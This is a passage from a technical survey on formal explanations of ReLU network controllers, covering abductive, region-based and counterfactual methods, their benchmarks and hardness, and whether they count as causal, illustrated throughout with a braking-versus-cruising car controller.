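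Bassan and colleagues compare four methods:

- The unrolled method joins k copies of the network into one large network and explains it as if it made a single decision. The verifier's problem becomes about k times as large, which can increase its running time exponentially.
- The separate method explains each step by itself and combines the results. It is fast and its answers are sufficient, but they may contain unnecessary features because it ignores the transitions.
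- The incremental method starts with every feature fixed at every step, then frees what it can at the first step, then at the second, and so on. The features it has kept already force the earlier actions, so each query needs only one copy of the network.
- The reversed method looks for small sets of features whose change could alter an action, known as contrastive explanations. It traces each set back through the earlier steps to check that the change is possible, then finds the smallest selection of features that includes at least one from every set.

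The methods were tested on two navigation tasks. In GridWorld, an agent moves through a 10-by-10 grid, with eight inputs for its position, the target's position and nearby obstacles. In TurtleBot, a wheeled robot has nine inputs, seven of them distances measured by laser. The networks had two hidden layers, with eight neurons each for GridWorld and 32 each for TurtleBot. Runs lasted up to 14 steps in GridWorld and up to eight in TurtleBot, with a time limit of three hours per step.

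The table gives the average time, the average number of features in the explanation, and the share of runs solved within the limit.

| Goal and method | GridWorld: time, features, solved | TurtleBot: time, features, solved |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, unrolled | 304 s, 33, 98% | 1,084 s, 6, 91.2% |
| Minimal, separate | 1 s, 34, 99.9% | 1 s, 24, 100% |
| Minimal, incremental | 1 s, 18, 99.7% | 764 s, 6, 97.1% |
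| Minimum, unrolled | 405 s, 14, 29.8% | 2,228 s, 6, 27.1% |
| Minimum, separate | 4 s, 35, 98.3% | 77 s, 17, 100% |
| Minimum, incremental | 1,396 s, 7, 17.9% | 637 s, 6, 28.8% |
| Minimum, reversed | 39 s, 7, 99.7% | 267 s, 5, 96.8% |

Explaining each step separately was fast but gave much longer explanations. For TurtleBot, it returned 17 features on average even when each step's explanation was the smallest possible, while the reversed method needed five for the whole run. The difference is partly because turning the robot shifts each laser reading to the neighbouring input, so fixing one reading also fixes another at the next step.

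The GridWorld results also show that minimal explanations can vary considerably in length. The unrolled and incremental methods both guarantee that no feature can be removed from an explanation, but one averaged 33 features and the other 18. In one eight-step run, the smallest explanation had five of the 64 input values. Most of them described the agent's position at the start, and one was an obstacle reading at the sixth step.

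The averages cover only the runs that each method solved, so the rows are not fully comparable. The unrolled and reversed methods should both find the smallest explanation, and so return the same number of features on any run that both solve. But the largest GridWorld explanation from the unrolled method had 32 features, while the reversed method solved nearly every run and never returned more than 16. Some of the unrolled method's explanations may therefore not have been the smallest possible.

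Bassan and colleagues also tested LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate how much each input contributed. They had each method select as many features as the smallest explanation contained, then checked whether those features guaranteed the actions. For single decisions in GridWorld, LIME's features did so in 15% of cases and SHAP's in 2%. In TurtleBot, the figures were 20% and 23%. For longer runs, neither method exceeded about 2%. The test was strict, because very few sets of that size may guarantee the actions and neither method is designed to find them. Still, it shows that a user should not treat a list of the most influential features as a guarantee.

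The guarantee for a run depends on the transition relation, which the developer must write by hand. The explanation may be longer than necessary if the relation allows impossible transitions, and it may be false if the relation excludes possible ones. For TurtleBot, the relation assumes that turning doesn't change the distance to the target, which would be only approximately true for a real robot whose wheels slip. A single-step explanation avoids this problem because it depends only on the network.

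### Explanations that cover regions

Abductive explanations fix features at exact values, so they cover almost none of the state space. "The closing speed is 0.5" describes a line across the square, and the user doesn't learn what happens at 0.6. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) defines *inflated* explanations, which replace each fixed value with the largest range that preserves the guarantee. Here, the speed can be anything below 1, and the rule covers 10% of the square.

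They also improve on the answer "both features" at a gap of 9 and a closing speed of 4, although the result depends on which range the algorithm widens first. Widening the speed first gives "g ≥ 9 and v < 9", which covers 9% of the square, while widening the gap first gives "g > 3 and v ≤ 4", which covers 28%. The original method repeatedly adjusts the ends of each range and checks the action each time. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) instead solves an optimisation problem for each end.

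Ranges can only describe boxes. For controllers with discrete states, *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does not require a fixed shape. Its search collects the whole connected set of states around the current one in which the action stays the same. If the example controller received only whole numbers from 0 to 10, this set would contain 65 of the 121 states. The set is exact and as large as possible, but a person would still need a short description of the states in it.

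Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, define a *space explanation* as any logical formula whose conditions guarantee the class. Region rules, ranges and abductive explanations are special cases. They compute new ones with Craig interpolation, a technique from logic that starts with two statements that cannot both be true. Here the first is that the inputs have their present values, and the second is that the network's equations hold and a different class wins. A solver proves the contradiction, and the algorithm extracts from the proof a formula that follows from the first statement and still contradicts the second. The formula can mention only the inputs, so it is a condition on the state, and every state that satisfies it gets the same class.

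For the state with gap g = 9 and closing speed v = 4, "v ≤ 6 and v ≤ g" is one formula that meets these requirements. It compares the two inputs with each other, which a range cannot do. The table compares the coverage of the possible answers for this state.

| Answer to "why did the car cruise?" | Share of the square |
|---|---|
| g = 9 and v = 4 (abductive explanation) | 0% |
| g ≥ 9 and v < 9 (ranges, speed widened first) | 9% |
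| g > 3 and v ≤ 4 (ranges, gap widened first) | 28% |
| g > 4.5 and v ≤ 6 (largest box) | 33% |
| g ≥ 4, v ≤ 6 and v ≤ g (region rule) | 34% |
| v ≤ 6 and v ≤ g (region rule without its irrelevant condition) | 42% |

Labbaf and colleagues compared these kinds of explanation on a network with 13 inputs and 50 hidden neurons that predicts heart attack risk. Abductive explanations left 38% of the inputs free on average and took 13 solver calls. Widening the values into ranges loosened 79% of the inputs but took about 40 calls. Interpolation loosened all of them with one call that took 0.04 seconds. The space it covered did not always contain the space covered by the ranges, so neither explanation was strictly more general.

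The formulas from interpolation were long, averaging 51 inequalities, one for each hidden neuron plus one for the rival class. A region rule has the same number before any conditions are removed. The network for handwritten digits, which has 200 hidden neurons and nine rival classes, likewise gave 209 inequalities.

They then applied the relevance test from the start of this section, removing every inequality not needed for the guarantee. This cut the average from 51 inequalities to between four and six, depending on the interpolation algorithm. The result suggests that most of the conditions in a trained network's region rules may also be irrelevant to the action, although these formulas are not region rules. Removing the inequalities took between 8 and 17 seconds per explanation, far longer than the interpolation. On a network with three hidden layers and 40 neurons in total, this step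 did not finish 50 explanations within two hours.

Labbaf and colleagues also offer an option that needs less computation. It keeps most inputs at their current values and describes how a few chosen ones interact. For one patient, it showed that the predicted risk became high as age rose and blood pressure fell. A developer could use it to see how gap and closing speed trade off in a controller with a dozen inputs, although the answer would hold only while the other ten stayed the same.

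Their tool scales well with the number of inputs. Its running time stayed fairly stable as digit images grew from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels, while that of VeriX, a tool for abductive explanations, rose steeply because VeriX makes one query per input. Adding hidden layers, however, slowed their tool more than VeriX. Controllers that read only a handful of sensors benefit little from scaling well with inputs, so the network's depth is likely to matter more for them.

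## Answering why another action was not chosen

A user who asks "why did the car not brake?" wants to know what would have had to be different for it to brake. Any answer therefore involves a counterfactual, a state in which the controller would have acted differently. To find one, an algorithm has to search across the decision boundary, which may lie many regions away, whereas it can explain the chosen action by finding conditions that guarantee it.

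### Searching by flipping neurons

Woods and colleagues give a second algorithm for this question. Its inputs are the network, the state and the rival action.

1. It finds the current region's inequalities, as in the "why" algorithm.
2. It adds the inequalities that make the rival action's score the highest, and checks with a linear program whether any state in the region satisfies them all.
3. If such a state exists, it returns the comparison between the two actions' scores in this region as the explanation.
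4. Otherwise, it lists every pattern that differs from the current one in a single neuron and repeats the check for each.
5. When a pattern passes the check, it returns the inequalities of the neurons that differ. If none passes, it flips two neurons at a time, then three, and so on.

The linear program in the paper's pseudocode maximises the state x itself, which has no single maximum because it has several components. A working version could maximise the rival action's lead over its closest competitor and accept the region only if this lead is above zero. This would also exclude regions where the rival action only ties.

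The search is fast when the rival action occurs in the current region or one flip away, but the number of candidate patterns grows quickly with the number of flips. A network with 300 neurons has 300 patterns at one flip, 44,850 at two and 4,455,100 at three. If each check took a millisecond, checking all the patterns at three flips would take about 74 minutes, and checking those at four flips would take almost four days.

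Most of these checks are wasted because most patterns match no state. For example, a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 300 neurons can produce at most 45,151 patterns, so at least 98.9% of the candidates at three flips match no state. Woods and colleagues describe their search as a march through adjacent regions, but their pseudocode lists every pattern at each number of flips. A march like Vincent and Schwager's would skip the patterns that match no state, because it crosses only faces that exist.

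If the controller never takes the rival action, the search goes through all 2^N patterns, where N is the number of neurons. The loop in the pseudocode has no stopping condition, so it would then keep looking for patterns with more flips than there are neurons. A developer can fix this by stopping the loop after N flips and reporting that the controller never takes this action, which is still useful to know. For 300 neurons, however, there are about 2 × 10^90 patterns, too many for any computer to search.

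Woods and colleagues acknowledge the exponential worst case but consider it extremely unlikely, because the search needs only one region that contains the rival action. They report no measurements to support this. They suggest running the checks in parallel and, as future work, identifying large groups of regions that cannot contain the rival action.

### Testing the answers on the example controller

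In the example controller, 42% of the square lies in regions that contain both braking and cruising states, and the algorithm stops at step 3 for states in those regions. One such state has a gap g of 5 and a closing speed v of 5.5. Its pattern is 110, and the car cruises because the cruise score of 2 is higher than the brake score of 0.5. The algorithm returns the comparison g − 3 > v − g in response to "why not brake?", which simplifies to v < 2g − 3.

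At a gap of 5, this condition becomes v < 7, which wrongly implies that the car would keep cruising at a closing speed of 6.5. The car brakes at that speed, with a brake score of 2.5 and a cruise score of 2. Neuron h3 switches on at a speed of 6 and makes the brake score rise faster, so braking starts at 6⅓, in the next region. The comparison is correct within its own region. If the gap shrinks instead, the comparison gives the right threshold, a gap of 4.25, because that state is still in the region. The algorithm could avoid the error by also returning the region's conditions, which would show the user that the comparison holds only up to a speed of 6.

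At a gap of 9 and a closing speed of 4, the pattern is 010. The car never brakes in that region, so the algorithm has to search further. If it flips h1 first, it reaches region 110, finds braking states there, and returns the condition that separates the two regions as the explanation, so the user is told that the car did not brake because v ≤ g. If it flips h3 first, it reaches region 011, and the user is told that the car did not brake because v ≤ 6. The answer depends only on the order in which the program lists the neurons.

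Neither answer gives a condition that guarantees braking. At a gap of 7 and a closing speed of 7.2, the speed exceeds the gap, but the car cruises because the brake score is 2.6 and the cruise score is 4. At a gap of 9 and a closing speed of 7, the speed exceeds 6, but the car also cruises.

The answers fail because the algorithm returns only the inequalities that separate the two regions and omits the one under which the controller chooses the other action. In region 110, the car brakes only where v > 2g − 3. Woods and colleagues call their explanation minimally complete because it contains "the minimum set of constraints" that distinguish the two outputs, but these constraints distinguish two activation patterns. A complete answer would give all the conditions for braking in region 110, which are g ≥ 4, v ≤ 6 and v > 2g − 3.

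In deeper networks, the returned inequalities may not even describe the difference between the regions. Xu and colleagues explain that flipping a neuron in one layer changes the coefficients of the inequalities in later layers. Suppose the example controller had the second-layer neuron ReLU(h1 + h3 − 1) from the first section, and that h1 and this neuron were both on. Switching on h3 changes the second-layer neuron's condition from v > g + 1 to 2v > g + 7. The algorithm would not report this change, because the second-layer neuron is on in both patterns. Xu and colleagues therefore call two regions adjacent only if their patterns differ in one neuron of the last layer considered.

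Woods and colleagues also suggest showing the user the range of each input in the current region and in the region that contains the rival action. This would not help at a gap of 9 and a speed of 4. The current region spans gaps from 4 to 10 and speeds from 0 to 6, while region 110 spans gaps from 4 to 6 and speeds from 4 to 6. The second pair of ranges lies within the first, so the user could not tell from them what would make the car brake.

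### Flips and distances

The algorithm searches in order of the number of flips, which Woods and colleagues treat as the distance between regions. A user probably cares more about how much the gap and the closing speed would have to change. The table compares the two measures for each part of the square where the car brakes, starting from a gap of 9 and a closing speed of 4. The second measure is the straight-line distance from that starting point to the nearest point in each part, which may lie on the decision boundary.

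| Region containing the braking states | Flips from 010 | Nearest point (gap, speed) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | (4.5, 6) | 4.92 |
| 011 | 1 | (9, 9) | 5.00 |
| 111 | 2 | (6.69, 7.46) | 4.16 |
| 100 | 2 | (4, 5) | 5.10 |
| 101 | 3 | (4, 6) | 5.39 |

The nearest braking states are in region 111, two flips away. The algorithm never checks them because it stops at one flip. The error is modest here, but the method sets no limit on it, since one neuron may switch only at the far end of the state space while several others switch close to the current state.

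The number of flips also depends on how the network is built, even when its behaviour is the same. Suppose the designer had replaced the term 2·h3 in the brake score with two identical neurons, as in an earlier example. Crossing the line v = 6 would then flip two neurons, so region 011 would be two flips away instead of one, and the algorithm would always return "because v ≤ g". The neighbour theorem covers deeper networks where one crossing flips several neurons even without duplicates.

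The distance between two states depends on how the developer measures it, not on how the network is constructed. The nearest state is (6.69, 7.46) if the developer uses straight-line distance. It is (9, 9) if the developer adds the changes in the two inputs, which total 5, and (6, 7) if the developer counts only the larger change, since each input changes by 3. Switching from metres to feet would also give changes in the gap more weight. The developer therefore has to choose a measure that suits the application and tell the user what it is.

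### Finding the nearest counterfactual

In Villani, Albini and colleagues (2024), in *PICE*, the aim is the nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance. The name stands for Polyhedral-complex Informed Counterfactual Explanations, and the method has three stages:

1. It finds all the linear regions of the network.
2. It cuts each region along the decision boundary, so that every piece has a single decision.
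3. It computes the nearest point in each piece that has a different decision and returns the nearest of these.

The first stage adds neurons to a pattern one at a time. If a combination of on and off neurons is impossible, the algorithm drops every longer pattern that contains it. After finding the possible patterns for each layer, it checks which of them can occur together.

For the example controller, the second stage turns the seven regions into 11 pieces, one for each rule in the earlier rule list. The third stage computes the five distances in the table above and returns (6.69, 7.46). Villani and colleagues prove that the method always finds the nearest counterfactual if the network makes any other decision. The method returns a single state, whereas the algorithm of Woods and colleagues returns inequalities. A developer could combine the two kinds of answer by also returning the rule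 for the piece where the nearest state lies.

The drawback is that the first stage must find every region, and even small networks can have very many. Woods and colleagues designed their search to avoid this full decomposition, but their search doesn't guarantee finding the nearest counterfactual. A march could keep the guarantee without visiting every region if it processed regions in order of distance from the current state and stopped once every remaining region was farther away than the best counterfactual found. In the example, it would stop after visiting regions 010, 011, 111 and 110, because every other region is at least 5 away.

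Villani and colleagues offer two faster variants. The *fast* variant draws random points around the current state and searches only the regions where they land. The *plausible* variant searches only regions that contain data points, because they consider a counterfactual in an empty part of the input space unrealistic. They trained networks with three layers of seven neurons on datasets about income and credit, and tested the methods on up to 1,000 inputs from each dataset. The table gives the average time and distance for two of the datasets. It also includes a widely used method by Wachter and colleagues, which adjusts the input gradually and does not guarantee the nearest counterfactual.

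| Method | Adult (income): time, distance | Lending (loans): time, distance |
|---|---|---|
| PICE, full | 63.5 s, 0.064 | 41.8 s, 0.015 |
| PICE, fast | 0.71 s, 0.507 | 0.67 s, 4.528 |
| PICE, plausible | 0.50 s, 0.064 | 0.48 s, 0.015 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 0.28 s, 0.687 | 0.009 s, 0.087 |

The fast variant saved time, but its counterfactuals were about eight times as far away as the nearest ones on Adult and about 300 times as far on Lending, where the older method was faster and found much closer counterfactuals. This is probably because random samples can miss the regions around the decision boundary, so the variant returns a point far beyond it. Villani and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability that the samples reach every region. However, the bound assumes samples spread evenly over a box, while the method draws them from a normal distribution centred on the current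 state.

The plausible variant was even faster and matched the full method's average distance on both datasets. The nearest counterfactual therefore usually lay in a region that contained data. A developer could try the same approach on a controller by using recorded states, though it may work less well for situations with few recorded states nearby.

These times are only a rough guide, because another test in the same paper lists 14 seconds instead of 42 for the full method on Lending, with the same average distance. A developer needs to decompose each network only once, since the regions don't depend on the state being explained. The networks had only 21 neurons and classified people, so the results give little indication of how long PICE would take on a controller with hundreds of neurons.

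### Nearest is not always most useful

The nearest counterfactual lies exactly on the decision boundary, where a tiny error can reverse the decision. Villani and colleagues sampled points very close to each counterfactual and found that only about half of them kept the new decision. To fix this, they continue a little farther along the line from the original input through the counterfactual:

robust counterfactual = y + r·(y − s)

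Here s is the original input, y is the nearest counterfactual, and r is a positive number that the developer chooses. With this adjustment, more than 98% of nearby points kept the new decision on both reported datasets. In the example, r = 0.1 moves the counterfactual from (6.69, 7.46) to about (6.46, 7.81), which is safely on the braking side. In general, the line could cross the boundary again, so the developer should check the adjusted point.

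The nearest counterfactual may also change many inputs slightly, which makes it hard to use as an explanation. On Lending, it changed 64 input values on average. The *sparse* variant of PICE lets only a few chosen inputs vary. It changed about three inputs, but the average distance rose from 0.015 to 2.13, and for 13% of the queries no counterfactual could be reached by changing only the chosen inputs. A developer can also restrict the search with linear conditions, for instance to states that the car could reach within a second.

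### Searching by distance instead of by region

An algorithm can find the nearest counterfactual without listing regions. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) uses the mixed-integer programs described in the previous section to do this. The method first searches within a very small distance of the current input and increases that distance exponentially until it finds a counterfactual. It then repeatedly halves the interval between the last two distances to locate the nearest counterfactual as precisely as the developer wants.

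Starting with small distances makes the problem easier, because many neurons cannot switch within a small area. Before each search, the method computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron's sum. If both bounds are positive or both are negative, the neuron's state is known and the solver doesn't need to check the other state.

Suppose a developer applies this to the example at a gap of 9 and a speed of 4, measuring distance as the larger of the changes in gap and speed. Within a distance of 2, the gap is at least 7 and the speed at most 6, so h1 and h3 stay off and h2 stays on. The solver has only one pattern to check, and the car never brakes there. Within a distance of 4, h1 and h3 can each be on or off, and the solver finds braking states. Halving the interval between 2 and 4 then leads to a distance of 3.

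The simplest way to compute the bounds is to add up the worst cases at each neuron, but these bounds become loose in deeper layers. Mohammadi and colleagues tighten them by replacing each ReLU with linear inequalities that enclose it and solving two optimisation problems per neuron. They report running times comparable to or shorter than those of gradient-based methods on three datasets of the kind used for loan and bail decisions. They note that an earlier exact method, based on a logic solver, might never finish on networks with as few as 20 neurons.

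Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2024), in *Manifold-Aligned Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks*, argue that mixed-integer programs still become intractable for large networks, because each neuron adds a yes-or-no variable. They return to solving one region at a time, since fixing the activation pattern removes these variables and leaves a small linear or quadratic problem. They search only "live" regions, which contain at least one data point with the desired outcome, so there are never more regions to search than such data points, however large the network is.

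If too many live regions remain, the method keeps only those containing the data points nearest to the current input. Tsiourvas and colleagues show that the chance of missing the best live region falls exponentially with the number of regions searched. This guarantee covers only live regions, so if a controller's records contained no braking at gaps above 9, the method would never search the small region in the example where the car brakes at such gaps.

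### Features whose change could alter the action

Another way to answer "why not brake?" is to name the inputs responsible. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features whose change could alter the action while all the others keep their present values. Let κ(x) be the action in state x, s the current state and B a set of features. B can alter the action if some state x satisfies:

xᵢ = sᵢ for every feature i outside B, and κ(x) ≠ κ(s)

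A set of features B is a contrastive explanation if changing only the features in B can change the controller's action, and this no longer holds after removing any feature from B. At a gap of 9 and a speed of 4, the car does not brake, and there are two contrastive explanations. One is the speed, because the car would brake at the same gap if the speed rose above 9. The other is the gap, because the car would brake at the same speed if the gap fell below 3.

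Every abductive explanation, as described in the previous section, shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, the action could change while all the features fixed by the abductive explanation kept their values, which would break its guarantee. More precisely, the abductive explanations are the minimal sets that include a feature from every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. Ignatiev and colleagues call this a minimal hitting set duality.

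The duality explains why the abductive explanation at a gap of 9 and a speed of 4 must include both inputs. At the same gap and a speed of 0.5, the speed is the only explanation of either kind. Once an algorithm has found all explanations of one kind, it can compute those of the other kind without running the network again.

A contrastive explanation contains little information on its own. A user who is given only "the gap" does not know whether the gap would have to shrink or grow, or by how much. The user also needs a *witness*, a particular state that differs only in the listed features and leads to another action. For the gap, one witness is the state with a gap of 0 and the same speed of 4.

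With more than two actions, the question also needs a specific target. Someone who asks a navigation robot "why not left?" wants to learn how it could have turned left, not how it could have turned right. The definition must therefore require κ(x) = q, where q is the action the user asked about. Ignatiev and colleagues call this the targeted version.

### Conjunctive counterfactuals

A witness shows what happens in one state but not what happens nearby. In their 2026 paper on counterfactuals, Ignatiev and colleagues extend it to a family of states. A *conjunctive counterfactual explanation* has a set C of features to change, a witness y, and a set D of features to hold at their present values. It guarantees that for every state x:

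if xᵢ = yᵢ for every i in C and xᵢ = sᵢ for every i in D, then κ(x) = q

All remaining features can take any value. In the example, raising the closing speed to 10 makes the car brake at any gap, so C contains the speed and D is empty. Changing the gap instead gives a much weaker explanation. Even at a gap of 0, the car cruises if the closing speed is below 1, so the speed must also be fixed at 4, and the explanation covers only the witness itself.

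The algorithm reuses the methods for the other two kinds of explanation. It first finds a contrastive explanation C and a witness y by testing whether each feature can return to its present value. It then finds an abductive explanation for y, a set of features whose values in y guarantee the new action. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that this explanation can always include every feature in C, so the algorithm needs to test only the other features. Those it keeps form the set D. For a controller with eight inputs, the two steps take at most 15 solver calls.

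The result depends on which witness the solver finds. Suppose that in the example it finds a gap of 9 and a speed of 9.2. The car brakes there, but at a gap of 10 and the same speed it would cruise, so the explanation has to hold the gap at 9. A witness farther from the decision boundary usually lets more features vary. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore include an optional step that changes the features in C to maximize the new action's lead. In the example, this step would raise the speed to 10, and the explanation would no longer have to fix the gap.

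They tested the method on ReLU networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons, trained on 21 datasets with 7 to 60 inputs. It produced an explanation for each of the 3,755 predictions, in a median of 0.08 seconds and a maximum of 28 seconds. At least half of the explanations changed a single feature, and the average was two. The table compares the number of features changed by this method and by three methods that return only one counterfactual point.

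| Method | Average features changed | Share of predictions where the conjunctive explanation changed no more features | Valid counterfactuals found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive counterfactuals | 2.1 | – | 3,755 of 3,755 |
| DiCE | 2.1 | 80% | 3,755 of 3,755 |
| Growing Spheres | 9.8 | 97% | 3,692 of 3,755 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 20.1 | 99.7% | 3,357 of 3,755 |

Ignatiev and colleagues caution against reading this as a ranking, because the method of Wachter and colleagues is designed to minimize the size of the changes rather than their number. DiCE is the fairest comparison, and it changed about as many features on average. The conjunctive explanations add the guarantee for other states, but for ReLU networks the guarantee often extended little beyond the witness. On average, only 17% of the features were free to vary, and 22% of the explanations covered only the witness. About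 a third of the witnesses lay very close to the decision boundary. Choosing better witnesses raised the share of free features to 22% and cut the share of explanations that covered only the witness to 12%.

The results vary widely between datasets. On one with nine inputs, which is similar in size to many controllers, 66% of the explanations covered only the witness even after this improvement. Widening the exact values into ranges would help, as it does for abductive explanations. In the example, "a speed of 10" could become "any speed above 9.5", and the car would still brake at every gap.

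A developer could also compute an abductive explanation for a point from DiCE or another method. Ignatiev and colleagues tried this and found that the DiCE explanations left about as many features free as their own. But 9% of the DiCE explanations omitted at least one feature that DiCE had suggested changing. In those cases, the user would receive advice to make a change that the guarantee did not require.

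### How hard the search can be

All these methods can take very long in the worst case. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews the proofs. For a ReLU network, deciding whether a counterfactual exists within a given limit on the change to the input, such as a maximum distance, is NP-complete. The search by Woods and colleagues is therefore not alone in having an exponential worst case, although it is slower than necessary because it tests empty patterns.

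One might hope to find a counterfactual that is nearly as close as the best one in less time. Artelt and colleagues prove that this is also hard, using an objective that combines two quantities:

error in reaching the requested output + λ · cost of the change

The number λ weights the cost. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within even an exponentially large factor of the best possible. This holds for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. The proof builds on 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions.

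The theorem assumes binary inputs, so it does not apply directly to a controller that reads continuous gaps and speeds. Artelt and colleagues write that the continuous case remains largely unexplored. Exact search is likely to be hard there too, since Mohammadi and colleagues note that it is formally similar to the NP-complete verification problem from the previous section.

These are worst-case results about how the difficulty grows with network size when the number of inputs is unlimited. For any fixed number of inputs, an algorithm can search all the regions in polynomial time, although the number of regions can rise steeply with each added input. The search may therefore be feasible for a controller with a few sensors, even if it has hundreds of neurons, but is unlikely to be feasible for one that takes camera images as input.

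Artelt and colleagues suggest that it may be reasonable to settle for a counterfactual with useful properties when the best one is too hard to find. An unfinished search can still be informative if it proceeds by distance, as Mohammadi and colleagues' method does. In the example, a search that stopped after ruling out distances up to 2 would not have found a braking state, but it would have proved that the car would have cruised even if the gap and the speed had each changed by up to 2. A search by flips that stops early gives no such guarantee, because ruling out every pattern within two flips does not rule out any particular distance.

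## Whether these explanations are causal

Woods and colleagues describe their region rules as "exact causal explanations". The algebra makes the rules exact, but their paper contains no definition of a cause and no argument for the word "causal". An argument on their behalf could run as follows:

1. The controller is a deterministic function, so its inputs alone determine its action.
2. An engineer can set those inputs to any values and observe the action.
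3. The inequalities of a region rule guarantee the action.
4. The inequalities therefore explain the action causally.

Any ReLU controller that always takes its highest-scoring action is deterministic, and the guarantee holds for it. Whether the explanations are therefore causal depends on how "cause" is defined and on whether the user is asking about the network or the road.

### What counts as a cause

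In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) separates general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about a single event, such as "the car's faulty brakes caused the accident". The second kind is called actual causation, and a user who asks why the car braked just now is asking about this kind.

Most recent definitions of actual causation go back to the philosopher David Lewis and rely on counterfactuals. Under the simplest version, which lawyers call the but-for test, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test fails when another cause would have produced the same effect. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so by this test Suzy's throw was not the cause, although most people would say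 it was.

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl deal with such cases using a structural causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for computing each one from the others. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and recomputes everything that depends on it. The example controller has this form. Its equations give h1, h2, h3, the two scores and the action, while the gap and the closing speed come from the situation. At a gap of 9 and a closing speed of 4, the car cruises. Setting the gap to 0 changes the brake score to 4 and the cruise score to 1, so the car brakes.

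In Halpern's 2015 version, a set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

- X had the values x, and the outcome happened.
- Some other values of X would have prevented the outcome, if necessary while certain other variables keep the values they actually had.
- No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

Suzy's throw satisfies the middle condition, as it should. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. The last condition is minimality, meaning that a cause must have no unnecessary parts. Halpern notes that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

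If a causal model contains only the controller's inputs and its action, and the inputs can vary separately, the actual causes under this definition are exactly the contrastive explanations from the previous section. This is because both definitions keep the inputs outside X at their present values. At a gap of 9 and a speed of 4, the gap and the speed are each a cause of cruising.

### From a guarantee to a cause

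A region rule gives conditions that guarantee the action. The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test is the definition of causation that suits it best. It counts a condition as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of this test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition.

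The conditions in a region rule are jointly sufficient for the output, but some may be unnecessary. The condition g ≥ 4, which made no difference at a gap of 9 and a speed of 0.5, fails the test, as do the other irrelevant conditions in the example's rule list. A region rule can therefore guarantee an output without all of its conditions causally explaining that output. Inferring a causal explanation from the guarantee becomes much more plausible once an algorithm has removed the irrelevant conditions.

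Removing redundant conditions can also hide a cause. For example, at a gap of 1 and a closing speed of 10, h1 adds 9 points to the brake score, h3 adds 8, and the cruise score is 1. An engineer can intervene on neurons as well as on inputs. If either h1 or h3 alone is set to 0, the car still brakes, because the other neuron adds more than 1 point to the brake score. The car cruises only if both are set to 0. Under Halpern's definition, the two neurons together are the cause, and each is part of it.

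*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) describes a measure called responsibility, which rates a cause by how many additional changes it needs before the outcome changes. Here each neuron needs one other to change with it, so each has a responsibility of one half on the usual scale. Yet the region rule is "if g ≤ 4 and v ≥ 6, then brake", with no condition for h1, because those two conditions already imply v ≥ g. The rule describes the region correctly, but a reader who took its conditions as a list of the neurons that produced the action would miss h1, the largest contributor.

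According to White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, the philosopher James Woodward also requires an explanation to include a generalisation that relates changes in the cause to changes in the outcome, so that a user can work out what would have happened if things had been different. They apply this to machine learning by treating a model's inputs as the causes and its prediction as the effect. A rule that ends in "then cruise" only describes where the action stays the same.

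Adding the region's score formulas helps but is not enough. At a gap of 9 and a speed of 4, the brake score is 0 and the cruise score is g − 3. Neither formula contains the speed, so a user would conclude that speed is irrelevant, although the car would brake at any speed above 9. White and d'Avila Garcez require the generalisation to extend from the current input to points just across the decision boundary. To meet this standard, an exact account would also need the formulas of the regions in between.

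### Contrast and closest states

The "why not" answers arguably come closer to the right form. The computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed more than 250 papers from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and found, as Hilton had, that why-questions contain an implicit "rather than" (see the first section). In his account, a good answer cites a difference between the actual case and the alternative and leaves out what they share.

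The difference must also be one that would have changed the outcome. According to Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, "if A had been true, B would have been true" holds if B is true in all the closest situations where A is true. At a gap of 9 and a speed of 4, the answer "because v ≤ g" from the search by Woods and colleagues fails this test too. Changing only the gap, to 3.5, makes the speed exceed the gap, but the car still cruises. Measuring closeness by straight-line distance gives the same result, since the nearest states where the speed exceeds the gap lie close to (6.5, 6.5), where the car also cruises.

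Ignatiev and colleagues construct an explanation that passes the test. They measure closeness by the number of inputs that change, collect every closest state with a different prediction, and join these with "or". For the same state, the result is "the speed is above 9 or the gap is below 3", with the other input unchanged in each case. This explanation is short because the closest states form two intervals. They warn that such explanations can be exponentially or even infinitely large in general, so they turned to the conjunctive counterfactuals of the previous section.

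### Setting an input and changing the world

A defender of region rules can reply that a network is a real mechanism and that setting its inputs is an intervention. The weights specify the network's equations exactly, so nobody has to estimate them from data the way medical researchers or economists do.

This reply is correct. "At a gap of 9, a speed above 9 would have made the controller brake" is a true causal claim about the network, and anyone with a copy of the network can check it. But the claim doesn't explain how that input could have arisen on the road. An engineer can change the gap and the closing speed separately in a computation, but on the road the current closing speed determines the later gap.

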